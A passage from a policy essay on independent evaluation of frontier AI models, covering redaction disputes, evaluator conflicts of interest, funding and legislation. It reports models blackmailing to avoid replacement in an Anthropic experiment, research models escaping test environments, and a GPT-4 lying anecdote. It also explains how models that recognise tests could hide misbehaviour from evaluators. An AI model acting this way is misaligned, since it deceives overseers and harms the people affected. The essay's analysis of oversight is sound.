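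Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, defended the redactions but acknowledged that they make METR's work harder to check. Liam Byrne, who chairs a committee of the British Parliament, asked for the full report or an explanation of each redaction (Faisal, 2026, *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report*). White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, also defended the redactions in a letter to the committee on December 4. White refused to provide the missing material, gave one general reason for all the redactions and called the loss of verifiability "a trade-off".

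Byrne (2026) replied the same day, accepted that the material might be too sensitive to publish and asked for a confidential copy by December 11. The request was shrewd because it separates the reasons for withholding the evidence. A parliamentary committee doesn't build AI models, so giving it the material would risk speeding up a competitor only if the material leaked. That could happen, since committees have many members and staff and publish much of the evidence they receive. Anthropic could reduce the risk by letting a few people read the report in a secure room, or by showing it to the UK's AI Security Institute, which already works with the company on the security of its models. The institute's staff could then tell the committee whether the missing evidence supports METR's conclusions.

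### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

METR's access exposed a problem that outsiders without it couldn't have found. In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said AI had significantly sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read the private version. According to Brinsa, that version put the central estimate just below two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the private indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

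The public wording was literally true. But if the estimate of 1.97 had a margin of error of 0.5, and errors in either direction were equally likely, the chance that the true figure was above 2 would be about 45%. A reader who saw only "not yet" would probably have guessed a much lower chance. However, Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low, which would reduce that chance.

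This is a mild case of reframing, and METR caught it within three months. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from that review too, but it did not redact this conclusion.

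### Evidence from conversations with staff

Apollo's agreement protects unfavorable findings more explicitly than METR's. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it cannot request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavorable. A company's reason for wanting a passage removed is hard to prove, however, because few sponsors will say that they dislike the result and almost anything about an unreleased model is confidential.

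Apollo could make the promise easier to check by publishing how many reassuring and worrying pieces of evidence OpenAI had it remove. Suppose Apollo wanted to use 20 of each, and OpenAI had it remove 4 of the reassuring ones and 14 of the worrying ones. Apollo could report those numbers without revealing any secrets. The imbalance wouldn't prove bad faith, since descriptions of weaknesses may be more sensitive than descriptions of strengths. But OpenAI would have to explain the imbalance rather than just call the evidence confidential.

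The rule on conversations is stricter. Apollo can't publish information based on what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI has a fair case for this, because an engineer may be guessing or may know only part of a system, and staff may talk more freely if an offhand remark won't appear in a public report.

But unwelcome news often begins as something an employee says. The expert testers' unease about GPT-4o began that way, and Apollo might have struggled to confirm it independently.

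If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo has one useful defense, which is to say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. A refusal on one point would attract attention, so OpenAI has a reason to confirm facts that are merely embarrassing. The defense would be much weaker if OpenAI refused routinely, because readers would learn nothing from any particular refusal.

Mowshowitz praises OpenAI for voluntarily choosing credible evaluators but argues that it has broken a larger promise. In September its chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match Anthropic's offer to embed evaluators with employee-like access. OpenAI's agreements instead give each group the access its assessment needs. Some former OpenAI safety researchers called the conditions unacceptable. OpenAI says the agreements are a first phase and fulfill a different commitment, made under a White House accord.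 Limited access also reduces what a careless or dishonest evaluator could leak, so the second phase will be better evidence of the company's intentions than the first.

Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, has a different job from the other three groups. It will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers to help them make improvements, although it plans to publish some of what it learns. Its work, though valuable, is therefore closer to consulting than to a public check.

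### Money, equity and friends

METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* says the organization accepts no payment for its risk assessments, which avoids the most obvious conflict of interest. METR is also well funded, reporting in August 2026 about $71 million in funding commitments over six months. That is seven times the annual budget of the US government's own testing center, though the commitments may cover several years.

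Companies give METR access to their models and free use of them, which it relies on for its own research and engineering as well as for evaluations. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) describes the same arrangement. A developer that fell out with METR could therefore disrupt its other work as well as an evaluation report.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets a similar standard for all the evaluators the company works with. They shouldn't own shares in Anthropic or depend on it financially or operationally. Operational independence is hard to achieve because nobody can evaluate an unreleased Anthropic model without the company's cooperation. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic provides equipment and workspace for the METR team.

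Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check because it has too few people, Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has, and METR's staff are too close to the people they assess. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a research center that also hosts some of them. Gyges points out that accounting rules would bar an auditor who had lived with or dated the people being audited.

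Gyges's strongest point is that the evaluators' authority can be revoked. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside some banks, but a bank can't remove its supervisors. Gyges goes too far, however, in dismissing METR altogether. A captured evaluator would be unlikely to tell the public that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate, as METR did in May, or that the company might have crossed its own warning threshold, as METR did in November.

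Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and the consulting firm Accenture. Accenture is far too large to depend on Anthropic's money, which would make it easier to resist pressure from Anthropic. But it has a commercial interest in the reputation of Anthropic's Claude models, because in December 2025 the two companies announced a joint business group to help clients adopt them.

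Transluce, another of OpenAI's four evaluators, handles conflicts of interest by publishing them. According to its *Independence and Transparency Policy*, 32% of its 2025 revenue came from Anthropic employees and 6% from OpenAI employees, all as unrestricted donations. It took nothing from the companies themselves and had carried out no paid evaluations by November 2026. It doesn't own shares in developers, and it bars anyone with a significant financial interest in a developer from evaluating that developer's systems.

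Those donations are a concern, because the donors probably get richer when AI companies do well. But the figures are public, so readers can take them into account. Transluce also refuses any funding that would give the funder editorial control. If most good evaluators did the same, a developer that wanted a veto would have to hire a bad one, and readers could learn something from that choice. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group that sets standards for the field, requires evaluators to publish a conflict-of-interest policy. A shared standard helps small evaluators most, because they can point to it instead of bargaining alone.

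### A common fund

Some reformers would rather have developers pay into a common fund that pays the evaluators. Suppose an evaluator earns $10 million a year, $4 million of it from one developer. Under ordinary contracts, a harsh report puts 40% of the evaluator's income at risk. With a common fund, the developer can't cancel the fee.

The developer may still be able to refuse access, though, which would leave the evaluator unable to use the money. The developer may also be able to choose which evaluator the fund pays, because no AI agreement in 2026 had anything like the random assignment used in Gujarat. Developers could object that few groups are competent to test frontier models, and that giving access to an unfamiliar group chosen by lottery would be a security risk. The fund's managers could answer most of that objection by drawing a name for each assessment from a short list of vetted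 evaluators.

### What law has tried to add

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI goes further than any contract in one respect. Under its safety chapter, which the European Commission published in July 2025, signatories agree to bring in qualified, independent outsiders to test their most advanced models for systemic risks. A company can skip this testing if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if the company searched early and found no qualified evaluators. The code suggests a public call for applicants, open for 20 business days, as one way to search.

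Both exceptions are reasonable, but companies are the first to judge whether they apply, and a developer could set requirements so demanding that nobody qualifies. The code also asks companies to include outside evaluators' reports in what they send to the EU's AI Office, while respecting confidentiality and the evaluators' control over publication. This gives a regulator, but not the public, a copy, which METR's British readers would like to have. Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta declined.

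American states have also taken up outside evaluation of AI models, in bills such as California's SB 813 and Illinois's SB 315. The version of SB 813 that Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025 would have let California's attorney general designate private organizations to certify AI models. Developers of certified models would have gained a defense against some lawsuits over injuries and damage.

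Legal protection for certified models gives developers a reason to seek out an evaluation, which a voluntary agreement can't do. But if certifiers compete for developers' business, the lenient ones will attract customers, as lenient auditors did in Gujarat. The attorney general could have withdrawn a certifier's designation, but only after noticing that its standards had slipped. A wrong certificate would also harm people injured by the certified model, who might lose lawsuits they would otherwise have won. If a legislature attaches legal protection to a test, the developer shouldn't choose the tester.

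### Clauses nobody has signed

The published terms of the 2026 agreements lack some protections that mattered in program evaluation, most importantly a promise that the work will continue. METR has only tentative plans to repeat its pilot, and Apollo's agreement lasts four months. In the ranking of protections for government evaluators, non-renewal was the weak point of even a strong contract. It is a bigger problem in AI because there are so few developers. An evaluator that loses access to Anthropic or OpenAI loses a large part of the field, whereas MDRC could lose one state and still work for others.

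A second evaluator would also help. The Gujarat reform included back-checks, but nobody has agreed to repeat a sample of METR's or Apollo's tests. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, likewise said of Anthropic's arrangement that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. METR and Apollo will both study whether OpenAI's models misbehave, so OpenAI could let each check a few of the other's results at little extra cost.

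Delay has been less of a problem so far. METR published its Anthropic report a week after its access ended, including the time for redactions, whereas the Troubled Families results took more than a year to appear. A written limit on the time for redaction would still be wise, because a company has more reason to delay when the findings are worse.

Finally, developers could agree to respond publicly to evaluators' findings. American agencies have 180 days to tell Congress what they will do about GAO's recommendations. An AI company could promise to publish, within a month of each report, which findings it accepts, what it has changed and what it has decided to leave alone. It could still disagree with findings and withhold technical details for security. This would be among the easiest of the missing clauses to accept, and it would be directly relevant to the 86% of serious findings for which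 researchers could find no adequate public response.

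## How far the lessons carry over to AI

The case for giving AI evaluators the protections that program evaluators have won rests on three premises:

1. AI developers have much the same motives as government agencies to hide bad results.
2. Developers control the same stages of an evaluation.
3. The protections worked for program evaluations by limiting that control, and nothing about AI stops them from working again.

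The premise about control carries over to AI best. The premise about protections needs the most qualification, partly because it depends on AI evaluations producing findings reliable enough to be worth protecting.

### Developers' motives

Like agencies, AI developers lose money and standing when a test goes badly. But a developer can also gain from an alarming report, whereas a training agency never gains from a report that its course failed. In *The AI Eval Political Economy*, an essay written when OpenAI's o1 was the model under discussion, Leicht points out that evidence of planning and scheming also supports a company's claim to be close to human-level AI. Developers can encourage such findings through the access they grant and the results they feature at launch.

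A company's motive to hide a finding depends on what the finding shows. It has more reason to hide a report that its model's safeguards don't work than a report that the model can find security holes, because the second also advertises the model's coding skill. A company that publishes many frightening results about its models' abilities may therefore still be hiding results about its failures to control them.

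### Control over access

Before release, a developer controls access to its model more tightly than an agency controls access to its program. Researchers don't need an agency's permission to survey people who took its training course, but nobody outside a company can run a model it hasn't released. In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that research models had got out of their test environments and compromised other organizations' systems. In the *Science* article *Who checks what AI can do?*, Holz credits the companies for reporting this but notes that outsiders had no way to discover or verify it. Outsiders also can't use freedom-of-information law with these companies the way Sedley's team did with British departments.

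After an AI model is released, anyone can open an account and test it, as GAO's investigators did when they tested four chatbots without warning. Evaluators of programs such as Head Start never had this kind of access. But companies can restrict accounts and block the requests that researchers use to look for faults, as Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* explains.

Delay also does more harm in AI, because a late finding may arrive after millions of people have started using the model. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that in April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute could not verify the final safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which left the public relying on OpenAI's word.

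Even a test that finishes before launch can be too late. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, says in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) that public release is "just no longer the important barrier for harm". The incidents Holz describes support this, since they involved research models. Some evaluators therefore want to test models during training, a stage at which evaluators depend on the developer for everything.

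### Secrets, speed and models that notice tests

A right to publish helped program evaluators a lot, but it is harder to grant in AI. NTIA's *AI System Access for Researchers and Other Third Parties*, a US government report, warns that outside access can endanger a company's trade secrets and its controls against misuse. Program evaluators also had to protect confidential information, mainly participants' personal records, but they could usually remove the names without weakening the result. In AI, the evidence itself may be dangerous, because an evaluator who says that a model can help build a weapon has to show somebody what the model produced.

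When the evidence behind an AI safety evaluation can't be made public, a regulator or a second evaluator could still see it. The need for secrecy is therefore a good reason to restrict who sees the evidence, but not to let the developer decide alone.

*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that evaluators also need secrecy. If a developer can read the test questions, it can train its next model on them, perhaps by accident, and the score becomes much less informative. The back-checkers in Gujarat arrived unannounced, but an evaluator who sends questions through the developer's servers gives the developer a chance to see them. Replacing a spoiled test can be expensive. One evaluator told Axios that a responsible test of whether models can exploit unpublished software flaws would require buying such flaws, at $50,000 to $100,000 each. A set of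 20 would cost $1 million to $2 million.

A simpler problem is that developers replace models so quickly that a report could meet Britain's 12-week deadline and still come out after the model's successor. AI evaluators need deadlines of days rather than weeks. They can also study things that change more slowly than models, such as how a company monitors its AI agents and who can stop a launch.

Models may notice that they are being tested, which is the problem with the least precedent. Apollo Research (2026) calls this evaluation awareness and warns that a deceptive model could look harmless during testing and behave differently afterward. Suppose an old model misbehaves in 3% of tasks and never recognizes a test. A new model misbehaves in 10% of real tasks, but it recognizes 80% of tests and behaves well in those. Evaluators will see the new model misbehave in only 2% of tests and conclude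 that it is safer, even though it misbehaves more than three times as often in real tasks.

A right to publish does not help when the evaluation itself produces a wrong finding. Apollo Research wants evaluators to have deeper access, including to a model's inner workings. That would help with measurement, but it would also make evaluators more dependent on the developer's goodwill.

### When ignoring a finding may be right

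Executives can sensibly ignore a warning based on bad science. School districts that kept D.A.R.E. could hardly defend themselves this way, because several controlled studies had reached similar conclusions. The defense is more plausible for AI developers, because evaluators themselves disagree about how good their methods are.

The best-known critique, *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025), came from twelve researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government evaluator. They compared studies of *scheming*, in which an AI system covertly and strategically pursues goals its developers don't want, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes.

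A chimpanzee named Washoe learned 132 signs and, on seeing a swan, signed "water bird". Researchers who had raised apes like her, sometimes as if they were their own children, collected the impressive moments and didn't ask how often they would occur by chance. Then the psychologist Herb Terrace, who had hoped to prove that apes could use language, recorded every interaction between a chimp called Nim and his trainers. He found that the trainers were unknowingly prompting the signs they wanted to see. Funders abandoned the field after Terrace published.

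Summerfield and colleagues find similar faults in research on scheming. Many claims rest on anecdotes, and studies often lack control conditions. Researchers haven't agreed on what would count as scheming, and they describe their results in exaggerated terms. In one famous anecdote, GPT-4 pretended to be blind while trying to hire an online worker to solve a puzzle meant to keep out bots, but a researcher had suggested the hiring site and done the browsing. In another study, researchers told models to answer certain questions wrongly, and the models did, which may only mean that models follow instructions.

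They also suggest a control. In some studies, researchers tell a model to finish a task at all costs, then tell it to shut itself down, and treat any wavering as resistance to shutdown. Researchers could give a model equally contradictory instructions about which dessert to recommend. If it wavers just as much, the original result reflects the contradictory instructions and not a drive to survive.

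### How others used the critique

Summerfield and colleagues wrote that they wanted better methods because the risks deserve to be taken seriously, and that not every criticism applied to every paper. Some readers still used their critique to dismiss existing research. David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, cited it as evidence of a methodology "effectively designed to grab headlines", according to Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*. Séb Krier of Google DeepMind wrote that most scheming papers skip basic rigor.

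The dispute was about an Anthropic experiment in which models played an email assistant that a company planned to replace, and threatened to reveal an employee's affair. Aengus Lynch, the lead author, told Transformer that the team had deliberately closed off the models' other options. If a model chose to email the chief executive, for instance, the researchers added to the scenario that the chief executive was on a plane. Lynch said the models could still have accepted being replaced. Evan Hubinger, who also worked on the study, said Anthropic had made it very clear that the setting was artificial and that researchers weren't necessarily to blame for how others read the result.

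In 2026 Sacks called the study "irresponsible", according to Fox Business' *Expert rips ‘irresponsible’ AI study over blackmail scenarios*. He said that its researchers had revised the prompt more than 200 times and that nobody had seen such behavior in the wild a year later. The 200 revisions matter a great deal for estimating how often models blackmail people, but much less for testing whether a model's training reliably prevents blackmail, because a single case shows that it doesn't, however many revisions it took to produce.

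Behavior that is rare per conversation can also happen often enough to worry about. If one conversation in a million put a model under similar pressure, and the model misbehaved in half of those, a service with a billion conversations a day would have 500 cases a day. The experiment doesn't estimate either rate, so it gives no grounds for alarm or reassurance about ordinary use.

Sacks's point about real-world use is also weaker than it sounds, because outsiders can't search companies' internal records for cases and users may not recognize or report them. The break-ins Holz describes weren't blackmail and don't necessarily show scheming, but they did affect real organizations.

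### Weak tests make good news weak too

An official who distrusts alarming results because the science is immature should distrust reassuring ones for the same reason. Cotra notes that companies report scores on alignment tests, although it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught the models to do well on them. AI evaluations outside safety research have weaknesses too. Transformer describes a review of 445 AI evaluations in many fields, which found that papers often failed to define their concepts and claimed more than their evidence justified.

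Suppose an official thinks there is a 20% chance that a model is dangerous. A weak test flags 60% of dangerous models and 40% of safe ones, while a strong test flags 95% and 5%.

| Result | Chance of danger after the weak test | Chance of danger after the strong test |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 27% | 83% |
| No alarm | 14% | 1% |

With the weak test, the official is right to give the alarm little weight. But a clean result from the same test still leaves a 14% chance of danger, which is too high to justify a launch. A developer that dismisses scheming studies as unscientific therefore shouldn't cite clean results from similar tests when it announces a model.

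Program evaluation was once immature too. Critics could tell which way the Westinghouse study of Head Start was biased because they knew how its researchers had matched the children. Weidinger and colleagues describe a similar history in car safety. The industry first blamed accidents on drivers, then accepted that a car's design affects who survives a crash, and in Europe later extended the idea to pedestrians and cyclists. Both fields improved by using imperfect measurements and correcting them.

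Waiting for the science to mature also has a drawback. Cotra (2026), in *Science and speculation*, defends cautious scientific standards because they let people with different starting beliefs agree, but points out that they are slow. Svante Arrhenius estimated in 1896 how much human emissions would warm the planet, but something like a scientific consensus took about 80 more years to form.

### Publishing evidence instead of verdicts

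In a September 2026 essay, Cotra suggests a way to use immature science without overrating it. Cotra argues that it is too early to talk of auditors verifying companies' safety claims, because most of the claims are too vague to verify or disprove. In Cotra's view, the field lacks concrete evidence about how risky models are and how well companies manage the risk, and evaluators should publish as much of it as they can.

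Publication would let outsiders judge the evaluators and help rival companies learn from one another. Competitors find it legally and socially awkward to trade details in private, so they study each other's public reports, which often contain too little detail for them to copy a method. Outside scientists could also contribute, and they stand to gain less than company staff from moving fast. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) notes that several developers share details with government institutes, but that testers sometimes work under severe time pressure, so a wider group of reviewers might catch what they missed.

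The prompts and transcript behind the GPT-4 anecdote aren't public, so outsiders can't tell how much the researcher encouraged the model to lie. Terrace, by contrast, could settle the argument about Nim because he had the recordings.

But evidence alone may not change many decisions. American cities adopted tested messages almost as often after a weak result as after a strong one. An executive deciding on a launch under a deadline also needs a recommendation. Leicht wants evaluations to lead to one, on a scale from "don't release this at all" to release without limits, though someone other than the evaluator could make it. If the recommendation comes with a date and the evidence behind it, critics can dispute it immediately and check later how well it turned out.

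### What evaluators stand to gain

Protecting evaluators gives them more power, so their motives matter too. Leicht observes that a dramatic result attracts press coverage whether a model misbehaves 1% or 50% of the time, which rewards evaluators for showing that misbehavior is possible rather than for measuring how often it happens. Many evaluators also share funders with the policy groups that lobby for more evaluation. Summerfield and colleagues make a similar complaint about research on AI scheming, most of which comes from a small, close-knit group of people who already expected very powerful AI soon.

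None of this makes a particular finding wrong, and developers have far more money at stake than evaluators do. But it is a reason to hold evaluators to the same rules they want for sponsors. Evaluators who register their tests in advance and promise to publish even dull results can't quietly publish only the frightening ones.

Leicht's remedy is to have less mission-driven, for-profit firms run the tests while governments and civil society groups decide which tests to order. That would make the testers look less like advocates. But the auditors in Gujarat were commercial firms too, so the remedy would work only if developers weren't the customers.

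### Do evaluations mostly help companies look responsible?

Some critics think AI evaluations do more harm than good. They argue that a company should have to prove its model is safe, but evaluations let it proceed until someone else proves the model is dangerous. Meanwhile, the company can advertise its work with respected evaluators who have no power to stop it, which program evaluators would recognize as symbolic use.

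Others besides opponents of evaluation share this worry. The Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, warns in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* that a badly built assessment system could "do more to protect AI companies than people". *Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes a statement in which METR had to explain that nobody should consider it to have audited GPT-4 or Claude, evidently because some people did. Leicht adds that each worrying result followed by an ordinary launch makes the next such result easier to ignore.

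One reply is that legislators can't require tests that nobody knows how to run, so voluntary work helps make binding rules possible. Recent events partly support this. In July 2026 the governor of Illinois signed SB 315, which will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent compliance audits from 2028 and publish summaries, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026).

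But the developer will commission the audit, which is the arrangement that failed in Gujarat. A compliance audit also checks whether a company met its obligations, and a company can meet them while releasing a dangerous model.

Another reply to the critics is that evaluations sometimes change what companies do. The Belfer Center researchers found some documented responses, but nobody knows what companies would have done without evaluators. They might have faced stricter laws sooner, as the critics suppose, or released the same models with less scrutiny. The critics' best point is that companies can use evaluations as advertising. Evaluators can limit this by stating prominently what they couldn't test and refusing to let companies cite their work as approval.

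### Old evaluation law and new AI systems

Governments have more leverage when they buy AI. In the Stanford article *The Law of Evaluation*, Ho, Martin and Tagal (2026) argue that existing US law on measuring performance and buying goods already authorizes federal agencies to demand serious tests. They open with a law school that nearly signed a license forbidding it to "test or review" the AI product it was buying, but got the clause removed. They want Congress or the White House to make such clauses unenforceable in government contracts for high-stakes systems.

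They also describe a trial of an AI assistant for staff who handle unemployment claims in Colorado. Staff liked it, and their work looked better than in the past, but they were no faster than a control group without it. Satisfaction scores or a before-and-after comparison would have misled a buyer.

The older laws show the risk of letting organizations set their own targets. Since 1993, federal agencies have had to set goals and report whether they met them, and many learned to choose goals they could meet. The Social Security Administration aimed in 2023 to process disability claims in an average of 164 days and took 218. It then set its 2025 goal at 215 days, so it could succeed with an average up to 51 days longer than the earlier goal. The border agency's system for flagging suspicious travelers and cargo beat all its targets, but none of them measured how often it flagged the wrong ones.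 AI developers who write their own safety thresholds face the same temptation to choose ones they can meet.

Legal authority also hasn't produced many evaluations. The Department of Homeland Security reported 26 AI systems in 2024 that could affect people's rights, and none of them appear in its 2025 evaluation plan. Ho and colleagues blame a lack of money and independence more than a lack of law, and propose that foundations pay for an "MDRC for AI" that could run trials quickly. Such an organization would suit systems already in use, where evaluators can compare people who have the tool with people who don't, but it would be less help with an unreleased model, which nobody can test without the developer's permission.
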